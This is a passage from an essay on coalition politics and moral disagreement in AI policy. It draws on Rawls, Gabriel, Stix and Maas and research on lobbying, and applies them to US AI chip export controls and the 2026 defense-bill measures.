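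Dana and the aide probably do belong to an overlapping consensus about democracy itself. They both think Congress may pass the bill and whoever loses the vote should obey the result, and each could give moral reasons for thinking so. This helps explain why people with different reasons may vote together, but it doesn't explain why Dana may keep quiet about hers.

### Gabriel's principles for AI systems

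Rawls's idea fits better when the question is which moral principles AI systems should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true morality and put it into machines. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for an overlapping consensus, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position or beliefs, and combining individual views by voting or a similar method.

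This is closer to Rawls's problem because the principles are meant to govern a whole area of life. Gabriel first considers each society's own principles of justice, but he thinks they won't be enough because some societies accept oppressive practices, decent societies still disagree with each other, and advanced AI may be hard to divide by country. So he looks for principles with support around the world.

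Human rights are his main candidate. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, some because they see a contract between citizen and state, and some because rights have proved a good way to promote welfare. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support are those against being harmed, and these rule out some actions but don't specify which goals an AI system should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. It is also unclear how a doctrine about what states owe individuals applies to a machine.

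The other candidate is the large collection of ethics codes for AI. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues, who analyzed 84 documents and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. They also found that the documents differed substantially on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to, and how to carry them out.

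Gabriel welcomes the disagreement about why the principles matter, since an overlapping consensus is meant to allow it. The disagreement about what they mean is a problem. If one person thinks fairness requires only an unbiased procedure and another thinks it also covers who gains and loses from AI, their shared support for "fairness" amounts to little agreement. The codes were also unrepresentative, because private companies had written the largest share and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to say the principles have an overlapping consensus behind them.

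Gabriel says that a real overlapping consensus would have to be inclusive, give concrete guidance and be stable, meaning that people keep endorsing the principles after seeing them in practice. He cites Rawls for this, but on the cited page Rawls asks whether people would keep to the agreement if their own side became dominant. Gabriel's test is more useful for an AI bill, because the bill's supporters will see what the law does long before any of them has enough power to do without the others.

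### How each side knows the others will keep to it

An agreement can fail even when everyone is willing to keep it. Rawls's reasonable citizens accept fair terms even when this goes against some of their own interests, provided that others accept them too. Each citizen therefore needs to know that the others will, and philosophers call this the assurance problem.

Hédoin (2023), in *In Search of a Stable Consensus*, illustrates it with a two-person game. Suppose the two people are legislators who have promised to support a chip bill, and that each can hold firm or trade the bill away for something else. With Hédoin's numbers, each legislator gets these payoffs:

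| | The other holds firm | The other trades it away |
|---|---|---|
| **I hold firm** | 3 | 0 |
| **I trade it away** | 2 | 1 |

Both legislators do best if both hold firm, but one who holds firm alone gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other holds firm, holding firm is worth 3*q* on average, and trading the bill away is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. So holding firm is better only when *q* is more than one half. The other legislator is making the same calculation, so each also has to think about what the other expects.

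A promise to hold firm doesn't help much. Each legislator gains if the other holds firm, so each has a reason to promise whether or not they intend to keep their word, and the other has no reason to believe them. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect anyone's payoff.

Critics have raised this problem for Rawls. On one influential reading, he thought that officials could reassure each other by arguing in terms of "public reason", meaning reasons that all citizens can share as citizens. But people can appeal to liberty and equality insincerely. Chung (2019), in *The Well-Ordered Society Under Crisis*, gives the example of Lee Seok-ki, a South Korean lawmaker whom a court sentenced in 2014 over an alleged plot to aid North Korea. Lee had argued that the country's National Security Act violated freedom of thought and expression. Chung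 thinks Lee used this liberal language to hide his aims. If so, others could not have learned those aims from his argument, even if the argument was a good one.

Kogelmann and Stich (2016), in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, proposed a more demanding way for officials to reassure each other. They would let officials argue from moral and religious doctrines that not everyone shares. A Christian official who wanted a Hindu colleague's support would then have to learn enough about Hinduism to offer reasons a Hindu could accept. An official who didn't care about the shared political conception would be less likely to do that work. The effort is therefore a costly signal of commitment, which they compare to a blood oath. They also concluded that diversity helps, because the signal takes more effort to fake when there are more doctrines to learn.

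Hertzberg (2018), in *Convergence's Democracy Problem*, replied that this argument overlooks voters. Constituents influence their representatives, so nobody knows how much any particular official sacrifices to send the signal. If the Christian official represents a district with many Hindu voters, learning about Hinduism may be an ordinary part of getting reelected. The colleague can't tell whether the official was making a sacrifice or seeking votes, and so can't take much reassurance from the effort.

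Chung built a formal model of the argument. Two officials are amending a constitution, and one of them may secretly want to impose a doctrine on everyone. An honest official gets *J* if both cooperate, 1 from exploiting a cooperative colleague, 0 if neither cooperates, and loses *S* if the colleague exploits them. Chung assumes that *J* is greater than 1 and *S* is greater than *J*. If the chance that the other official is an impostor is *p*, and honest officials cooperate, then cooperating is worth (1 − *p*)*J* − *pS*, while refusing is worth 1 − *p*. Honest officials stop cooperating once *p* exceeds

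(*J* − 1) / (*J* + *S* − 1).

Under Chung's assumptions this is always less than one half. For example, if *J* is 2 and *S* is 4, it is 20%, so cooperation would collapse with four honest officials for every impostor, or slightly fewer.

Public reason doesn't help in this model, because impostors use it as readily as anyone else. Learning the other official's doctrine sometimes helps as a signal of honesty, but learning it for certain takes as many units of effort as there are doctrines in the society. An impostor who would gain more than that from taking over will make the effort, and the signal then won't distinguish honest officials from impostors. Chung found that the method works only when the impostors' ambitions are modest relative to the number of doctrines, and that even then it can fail. More diversity makes the signal harder to fake, but it may also bring in fanatics who are willing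 to put in more effort.

These results are about a single, practically irreversible change to a constitution. Legislators deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a colleague who breaks a promise, so a chip coalition's prospects are probably less bleak. Chung also points out that if everyone were willing to cooperate once others did, someone could solve the problem by going first. A legislator can do this by cosponsoring a bill before anyone else has.

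Hédoin defends Rawls differently. Members of a political community may share an understanding of what certain public acts mean, so that when an official gives public reasons in an assembly, everyone expects everyone else to keep the agreement. Cosponsoring a bill might work like this in Congress. But Hédoin accepts that the solution is fragile when some people are unreasonable, and it is not much use when the parties don't know who belongs to the community.

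### What Dana's silence does to the signal

Kogelmann and Stich's argument seems at first to favor Dana. She took the trouble to learn about the Chinese military to give the aide reasons the aide could accept. The Christian official did roughly the same.

But the effort is impressive because the Hindu official knows that the other official is a Christian. The aide thinks Dana is a hawk, and hawks are expected to know about the Chinese military. Because Dana hid her own reason, the aide can't see that she made an effort. If she had said that she was mainly afraid of losing control of AI and had then made a careful military case, the aide might have taken the work as a sign that she was serious about the coalition.

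It would have been a modest sign. Hertzberg's objection applies to lobbyists too, since Dana's donors may pay her to learn military arguments, and those arguments are easy to find in Washington. Admitting to an unpopular fear could be a better signal, because someone who only wanted to please the aide would leave it out. But an aide who already worries about losing control of AI would learn little from hearing Dana agree.

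Disclosure would also help the aide judge what might lead Dana to drop the bill. An aide who thinks she is a China hawk will watch relations with China instead of research on whether AI can be controlled.

Dana's silence also makes it harder for the coalition to become firmer, because the aide can't come to share a reason that Dana never mentions. Catholics and Protestants first tolerated each other because they had to, and over time many came to believe in toleration. Hawks who work with people like Dana might similarly come to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, or Dana might come to care more about the balance of military power.

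### Three groups, five years

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a coalition's members have different reasons for supporting a policy. Suppose three groups support it, and each has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of still supporting it in five years. Suppose also that the groups' decisions are independent, so that one group leaving doesn't change the chance that the others will.

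The policy is more likely to last if it can survive the loss of one group. If it needs all three groups, the chance that it survives is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If any two are enough, it also survives when exactly one group leaves. This can happen in three ways, each with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, which adds about 38 percentage points and brings the total to about 90%.

Groups that support a policy for different reasons may still abandon it at the same time if those reasons depend on the same assumption. A hawk, a human rights campaigner and Dana want chip controls for different purposes, but all three assume that the controls keep advanced chips out of China. If that turned out to be false, they could all lose their reasons for supporting the controls.

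Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an event, and that otherwise the groups decide independently. Each group's chance of staying when the event doesn't happen has to be about 89% to keep its overall chance at 80%. The table compares this case with some others in which each group also has an overall 80% chance of staying.

| How groups leave | Survival if all three are needed | Survival if any two are enough |
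|---|---|---|
| Never more than one group leaves | 40% | 100% |
| Independently | 51% | 90% |
| 10% chance of a shared failure, otherwise independently | 63% | 87% |
| All together or not at all | 80% | 80% |

When groups are likely to leave together, a coalition that can spare a member is less likely to last, because the members it would fall back on may leave too. A coalition that needs everyone is more likely to last, because any departure ends it and there are fewer separate occasions for one to happen. This assumes that the shared risk replaces some of the separate ones. If it is an additional risk, it hurts both kinds of coalition. An added 10% chance of shared failure would lower the chance of lasting from 51% to 46% for the coalition that needs everyone, and from 90% to 81% for the one that can spare a member.

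Now suppose that lobbyists from all three groups visit the aide and talk only about the Chinese military. The aide will reasonably conclude that the groups share one reason and will stay or leave together, which gives the policy an 80% chance of surviving. If their real reasons are independent and the policy needs all three groups, the chance is actually 51%. The aide's boss may then use a good deal of political influence on a law that has about an even chance of losing its majority within five years.

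## The proposal to use such agreements in AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy, but for a different coalition from Dana's. Theirs consists of researchers who all want AI to benefit society but disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Some work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and others on the long-term risks of much more capable systems.

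Stix and Maas thought the split between these groups was fuzzy and partly a misperception, but they worried that believing in a split can help create one. They also thought time was short, because AI policy was a young field and they expected its ways of framing problems to become harder to change. If the two groups competed for attention or quarreled in public, policymakers might start treating them as rival interest groups instead of as experts with a common agenda.

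### When to set a disagreement aside

The proposal applies only when a disagreement looks fairly intractable and both sides want to address an urgent practical problem. A disagreement counts as intractable if nobody expects to settle it soon, or if the parties lack the time to reason it through. Stix and Maas apply the idea to scientific uncertainty as well as to disagreements about values, especially when nobody knows how to get the information that would settle the scientific question.

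Such agreements suit AI policy, where much of the dispute is factual. For example, some researchers see the strange ways present-day AI systems sometimes fail as small-scale versions of the trouble people will have in giving advanced AI the right values. Others think this reads too much into the failures. Both sides have seen the same failures, so more examples may not settle the disagreement.

Other disagreements are about what is worth doing now. Someone focused on the long term may expect today's problems to have little lasting effect, or may think future systems will be so different that today's policy work will be wasted. Stix and Maas reply that surveillance, job automation and military AI will probably become more disruptive as the technology improves, and that a society that handles them badly will be more vulnerable later. They also doubt that many people firmly believe it's too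 early to make policy.

These replies make the proposal harder to defend. If the disagreements are often exaggerated, as Stix and Maas argue, some of them may be resolvable, and the two groups should talk those through instead of setting them aside. The proposal works better for the dispute about how to interpret present-day failures, which may well outlast the next few votes. Stix and Maas partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that they assume AI issues are urgent and the underlying debates are intractable, and that others might contest either assumption.

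### Three earlier technologies

Stix and Maas describe three earlier technologies to show why division matters. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, two prominent figures in nanotechnology, publicly debated whether machines could build things molecule by molecule. Popular science media turned the debate into a polarizing controversy, which influenced policy and research agendas, according to one study they cite. Stix and Maas think the divided field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

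Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is a more encouraging example. Scientists worried that experiments might create new infectious diseases, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to set shared standards. Stix and Maas cite the argument that this open discussion increased public interest and gave policymakers a better basis for debate.

The remaining case is the joint effort by technical and social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. They agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with changing how officials thought about nuclear deterrence, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

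Three cases chosen to illustrate a point can't show how often unity helps, and each has other possible explanations. The 1972 treaty, for example, also required two governments to see some advantage in signing it. More importantly, Stix and Maas don't show that the scientists at Asilomar, or the opponents of missile defense, had conflicting deeper reasons that they agreed to set aside. The cases suggest that experts who agree can be influential, but not that experts who disagree can become influential by setting their disagreement aside.

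### What the two groups might agree on

Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the groups could cooperate. One is publishing research that others might misuse. People concerned with present harms worry about crime, misinformation and the abuse of vulnerable groups, while people concerned with long-term risks worry that advanced AI will eventually be developed in the open. Both could support norms that make researchers more cautious.

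Another area is the regulation of military AI, where activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together for years. Both camps also have reason to support policies against AI-generated disinformation, since a society that can't inform itself will handle any danger badly.

The last area is protecting people from hidden attempts to steer what they see and think. People worried about the present may object to companies that profit from surveillance, while those worried about the distant future may fear "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones. Both groups could support a law that requires those who use tools for hidden influence to disclose them and holds them accountable for their use.

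Stix and Maas expect cooperation to reduce public confusion and to give policymakers integrated proposals from a single community of experts. They also expect it to help carry lessons between fields such as healthcare and the military, which often face versions of the same problem. They think the resulting rules would last longer, because they would neither depend on AI advancing nor become obsolete if it does.

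That last benefit depends on the policy. A duty to disclose hidden steering makes sense whether or not AI improves much, but a duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations is more fragile, because whoever sets the threshold has to guess which runs will matter in a few years.

### The limits they admit

Stix and Maas warn that these agreements may be brittle. Because the parties haven't examined their underlying disagreement, they may not know which future question will divide them. For example, in setting norms for publishing research, both groups might agree that developers should be careful with models that criminals could misuse, but disagree about whether a company may release a powerful model for anyone to download. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that safety researchers study open models mainly as a misuse problem. Researchers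 who draw on AI ethics also consider who controls AI and who can afford to use it, and these concerns can be a reason to favor release.

Such agreements are also stopgaps. If the groups rush to agree on one policy, they may end a discussion that would have led them both to prefer a different policy.

The groups may also agree on something too vague to be useful. Stix and Maas give the example of "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which isn't a policy, unlike a certification scheme that specifies safety tests. If the groups settled on the vague statement, they would stop debating their principles without getting a policy. Gabriel found a similar problem in AI ethics codes, which shared words like "fairness" but used them with different meanings. To avoid this problem, Stix and Maas propose tying every agreement to a concrete policy goal.

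### Does a united front have more influence?

The proposal rests on the assumption that a community's influence on policy is "significantly stronger if they act as a united front". Stix and Maas acknowledge this, but offer little evidence for the assumption apart from the three histories. Political scientists have studied the related question of whether lobbying coalitions do better when their members are unlike each other.

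Such coalitions are common. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) describes research by Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez, who found that American interest groups divide along party lines in elections but form more mixed alliances over legislation. In 2018, for instance, environmental justice groups and oil industry associations jointly opposed a change to the rules on selling gasoline with 15% ethanol.

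In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, political scientist Geoff Lorenz describes his study of more than 4,700 bills introduced in five successive Congresses, starting in 2005. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters represented many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Lorenz argues that committees have little time and prefer bills that can survive later votes, and that varied support is a sign that a bill can. Varied support mattered more when the two parties shared control of the government and bills needed wider support.

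Lorenz gives the 2017 tax cuts as an example. More organizations opposed the bill than supported it, but the opponents represented a narrower range of interests, and the bill passed.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely to on issues that attracted little. Diverse coalitions are hard to run, and their members risk their reputations by joining. Junk argues that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks on a prominent issue, because policymakers worry more about decisions that lack broad support and the members have more reason to cooperate.

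Government agencies may respond differently from legislators. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analyzed public comments on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. (The 2024 proposal on compute reporting was a rule of this kind.) Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions that combined different types of organization, but didn't favor those from bipartisan coalitions. Coalitions also had more influence when an issue got little attention. This last finding isn't quite comparable with Junk's result, which seems to conflict with it, because Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones, while Dwidar's finding about attention concerns coalitions generally. Agency officials also don't run for election.

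In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), Dwidar studied groups that represent women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. When these groups lobbied for their most disadvantaged members, working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence, but having diverse partners and more money was. In *Power to the Partners* (2025), Dwidar cites four earlier studies that found no connection or an inverse one between coalitions and policy outcomes, and five that found a positive one.

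One of those five, *Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017), is a mostly qualitative study of the years before the American welfare reform of 1996. Phinney argues that advocates for the poor made up for having little money by forming coalitions with unlikely partners, which let them pool different resources and convey information to policymakers. This helps explain how a mixed coalition might gain influence, but a study of one reform can't show how often that happens.

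Cause and effect are hard to separate in all of this research. A bill may attract a wide range of supporters because it is likely to pass.

The studies also mostly measure differences between types of organizations, such as businesses and charities, rather than between their reasons. By that standard, two sets of researchers at universities and nonprofits might barely count as diverse, however much they disagree about the future of AI. The chip coalition would probably count as more diverse, and chip controls now attract a lot of lobbying. So the evidence may support Dana's coalition better than the one that Stix and Maas proposed.

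### What later writers have made of it

The proposal doesn't seem to have attracted much of a following. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarized it soon after it appeared, but later work has mostly measured the split or suggested other ways to deal with it.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers still work largely separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

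Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how each of 3,555 papers dealt with the other field, and checked some of the results by hand. About 95% didn't seriously engage with it. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without examining the tensions between them, 59 tried to connect the fields while addressing their disagreements, and 32 attacked the other side's approach.

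These figures don't show that the proposal failed. Two groups can support the same law without writing papers together or discussing each other's work.

Stix and Maas recommend something close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share conferences and committees but avoid their deeper disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that this can help build broad coalitions and show regulators a united front. But they warn that problems involving both fields may go unnoticed, and that people may use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities. They prefer that the groups work on shared problems while being explicit about where they disagree.

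### Who knows about the disagreement

Stix and Maas wrote about groups of researchers who publish their views, so each group knows roughly what the other thinks. If they set their disagreement aside, they do so together. Dana may be right that she and the aide wouldn't settle in half an hour whether AI could escape human control, but she set their disagreement aside without telling the aide, so she decided for both of them that it wasn't worth discussing.

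The members of a coalition may be open with each other but not with the officials they lobby. Stix and Maas want policymakers to see one community of experts with a coherent agenda, but they don't discuss how much the community should reveal about its internal disagreements. Suppose both groups sign a letter supporting a rule on disinformation. They could write, "We disagree about the long-term risks of AI, but we all support this rule," or leave out the first half. Leaving it out wouldn't change their agreement with each other, but officials would know less about it.

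The lobbying research gives them a practical reason to include the first half. A diverse coalition impresses policymakers because they can see that it is diverse. During the fight over welfare reform, Congress considered a "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Advocates for the poor opposed it because it would hurt children, and opponents of abortion feared that it would lead to more abortions. The Senate dropped the cap from its bill in September 1995. The abortion opponents' position was striking because nobody mistook them for ordinary welfare advocates. When Dana passes for a China hawk, the aide can't see that the coalition is diverse.

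The studies don't compare open coalitions with ones whose members hide their reasons, so Dana can't learn from them what she would lose by being candid. If the aide thinks the fear of AI escaping human control is absurd, he or she might think less of the bill after hearing that Dana has that fear.

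## Chip export controls: where the reasons agree and where they part

The United States introduced export controls on AI chips in October 2022, so their supporters have had four years to find out where they disagree. In that time, two administrations have tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again. Officials have usually cited national security, both when restricting exports and when allowing more chips to go to China.

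### Who backs the controls

People who fear AI itself value the controls for limiting how many organizations can build dangerous systems. About a week after the first rules came out, poppinfresh (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the rules would affect existential risk, in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as one of the most vocal advocates of chip controls. Amodei also published a somber essay on the risks of advanced AI in January 2026.

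Anthropic also has commercial reasons to support the controls. In May 2026 it published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies keep a decisive lead in AI by tightening the controls and one in which China nearly catches up. Jones (2026), a critic of the document, finds three requests in it: tighter chip controls, action against distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's), and help with exporting American AI. Jones thinks the last is the most clearly self-interested. Anthropic may well be afraid of AI, but it would also benefit from having weaker competitors.

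The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, makes the military case more simply. It wrote that the controls "simply seek to keep [American AI] out of the PLA's hands", referring to the Chinese army (FDD, 2025).

Other people want to keep the technology from a government that uses it against its own citizens. The Bureau of Industry and Security acted on this reason before any AI chip rules existed. In October 2019 it restricted sales to Chinese police agencies and surveillance companies because of their part in repressing Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

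Protecting American industry can mean protecting the companies that buy chips or the companies that sell them. Senator Banks's 2025 proposal would have given American buyers priority. The sellers would rather have more customers. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep chip controls out of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, for the sake of the American chip industry.

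These reasons can also merge. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden administration erased the distinction between economic interest and national security. If so, some officials who wrote the controls might not have been able to say which of the two they were serving.

### From the first rules to the H200

The 2022 rules barred American companies from selling China a range of AI-related products. In November 2023, the Bureau began requiring a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

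In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing and also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Many countries would have faced a cap on the chips they could install through 2027. Converted from the government's units, the cap in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) works out to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government could get up to twice as many by promising to protect the chips.

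Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. This left people unsure which of the older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau said in guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along.

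The administration also changed its policy on sales to China itself more than once. In April 2025 it required licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In July it said it would grant the licenses. In January 2026 the administration made it possible to sell the much more powerful H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

To export H200 chips to China, the seller has to confirm that they won't go to restricted military or intelligence users, and an outside laboratory has to test each shipment. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* also describes a cap on the processing power sent to China, set at half of what American customers receive. China could therefore get up to a third of the two countries' combined supply, and the amount allowed would rise as Americans bought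 more. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports a 25% tariff as well.

The conditions suit some of the coalition's reasons better than others. The ban on military use should satisfy the hawks if someone can enforce it. The cap keeps most of the supply for American buyers. But none of them limits what a civilian Chinese company may build, which is what someone who fears AI itself would most want to limit.

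### Selling chips for the sake of security

When the H20 sales resumed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips from them. Officials didn't defend the sales by saying that trade mattered more than security.

This is a real national-security reason. If Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia's chips, Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers, and the United States can threaten to cut off the supply. But this reason supports the opposite decision from the one FDD wants. FDD worries that chips will reach the Chinese army, whereas Lutnick worried that Chinese developers would learn to do without American chips.

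The coalition had no shared answer to this, because its members had agreed that China shouldn't get the best chips but hadn't settled why. The export statute didn't settle the question either, since an official can argue that selling a second-best chip reduces China's military potential in the long run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the H200 decision, together with growing interest in Congress in restricting rented access, sent "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to accomplish. That is roughly what one would expect when somebody has to decide a hard case under a policy that people support for different reasons.

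The episode was especially awkward for anyone in Dana's position. If she had told the aide only about the Chinese military, a colleague of Lutnick's could answer her on that point alone, and she would end up debating the market share of Chinese chipmakers. Her own reason is harder to answer this way, because an AI system that escapes human control is just as dangerous when it runs on imported chips. She might even see some use in dependence on imports, since a country that can be cut off is easier to hold to a treaty, but then she would want officials to plan for the treaty.

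The argument also assumes that China will keep buying. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s there and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Less advanced chips had still brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. So the H200 policy doesn't seem to have created much dependence, although a year is a short time to judge it.

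### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a data center in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for chips bound for any data center in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, because officials think buyers there may pass them on. The rule makes an exception for companies based in the United States. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

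"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one site or across several linked ones. The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. With 16-bit numbers, these could do 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

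At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size that companies would have had to report under the 2024 proposal, would take a little over four years. The threshold is therefore far too low to single out the largest training runs. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep Chinese companies from getting much computing power of any kind. Someone who only wanted to prevent the most dangerous runs could have set the threshold much higher, and would have applied it to American customers too.

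Officially, the rule was meant to prevent evasion and protect security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said in its press release that the rule would stop companies from using rented chips to get around the limits on shipping them. It also said that the United States is committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology, which was the reason for selling more chips. According to the bureau, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so even the bureau may not be the right office to ask about the motive.

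*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's references to "Super Intelligence" chips and models, which could mislead a reader who fears AI itself. In the press release, "Super Intelligence" is just the administration's term for advanced AI, and the danger the release describes is that foreign companies will get access to the technology.

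### The measures in the defense bill

Congress has meanwhile been trying to put stricter controls into law, which would make them harder for an administration to undo. In July 2026, Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defense bill. Beijing denounced this and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, as Xi Jinping and President Trump met, Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump on the issue (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

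On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the final bill. As of December 4 the measures were not law. Negotiators had not yet released the text, which both houses would then have to pass and the president would have to sign.

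The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict rented access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track chips after they leave the country. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States.

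Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supports all three along with Banks. In her summary, the United States shouldn't send chips to China, shouldn't send the equipment to make them, and should tag any chip that leaves. Her summary includes no reasons for these policies, which makes it a clear example of the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. Banks and Warren may have to discuss their reasons later, because someone will have to decide whether to extend the ban beyond its minimum term of 18 months, and the 30-day window would bring individual licenses before Congress. For example, people concerned about military use, human rights or AI itself could easily reach three different answers on an application to sell a mid-range chip to a Chinese hospital chain.

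The coalition can also lose, as its last attempt shows. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, successfully lobbied to remove Banks's earlier measure from the defense bill. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million on the effort, and asked why it now claimed to favor his bill. Huang didn't recall the comment Banks was asking about.

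### Where the reasons part

Supporters of the controls disagree about four design questions. The table gives the answer each reason seems to support on its own. People usually have more than one reason, and they may disagree with me about some of the cells.

| | Fear of AI itself | Chinese military | Repression | American industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sell freely to allies?** | Not without safeguards | Yes, if the chips stay there | Yes, if they respect rights | Yes |
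| **Rent chips to Chinese companies?** | Perhaps, with monitoring | No | Not for surveillance | Chip sellers yes, AI developers no |
| **Trade controls away in a deal with China?** | Yes, for limits on dangerous AI | Only for a military gain | Only for better treatment of citizens | Yes, for markets or minerals |
| **Limit American developers?** | Yes | Only to keep models from enemies | Only on sales to abusive governments | No |

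The Diffusion Rule was closest to the first answer on allies. Its stated aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. A hawk could support this as a way to stop smuggling, but would see little point in capping chip exports to an ally whose customs officers they trusted. Someone who fears AI itself might want the cap anyway, because developers in friendly countries can also be careless.

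On rented chips, *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes nearly the opposite of the November rule. Its writer would restrict all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The owner of the data center could then cut off a dangerous training run, which nobody can do once the chips are in China. The writer admits that China would probably find the offer condescending. A hawk could more strongly object that the customer can copy the finished model back to China. The proposal has little support in the House of Representatives, which passed a bill against rented access by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

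The United States has already traded controls away, though not for anything to do with AI safety. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the affiliates they own. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, it suspended the extension for a year. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains. This shows that the United States can get concessions from China by easing controls, but also that supporters of the controls don't get to choose which concessions a president accepts. Someone who backed the controls as a future bargaining chip for an AI treaty could see them traded for minerals instead.

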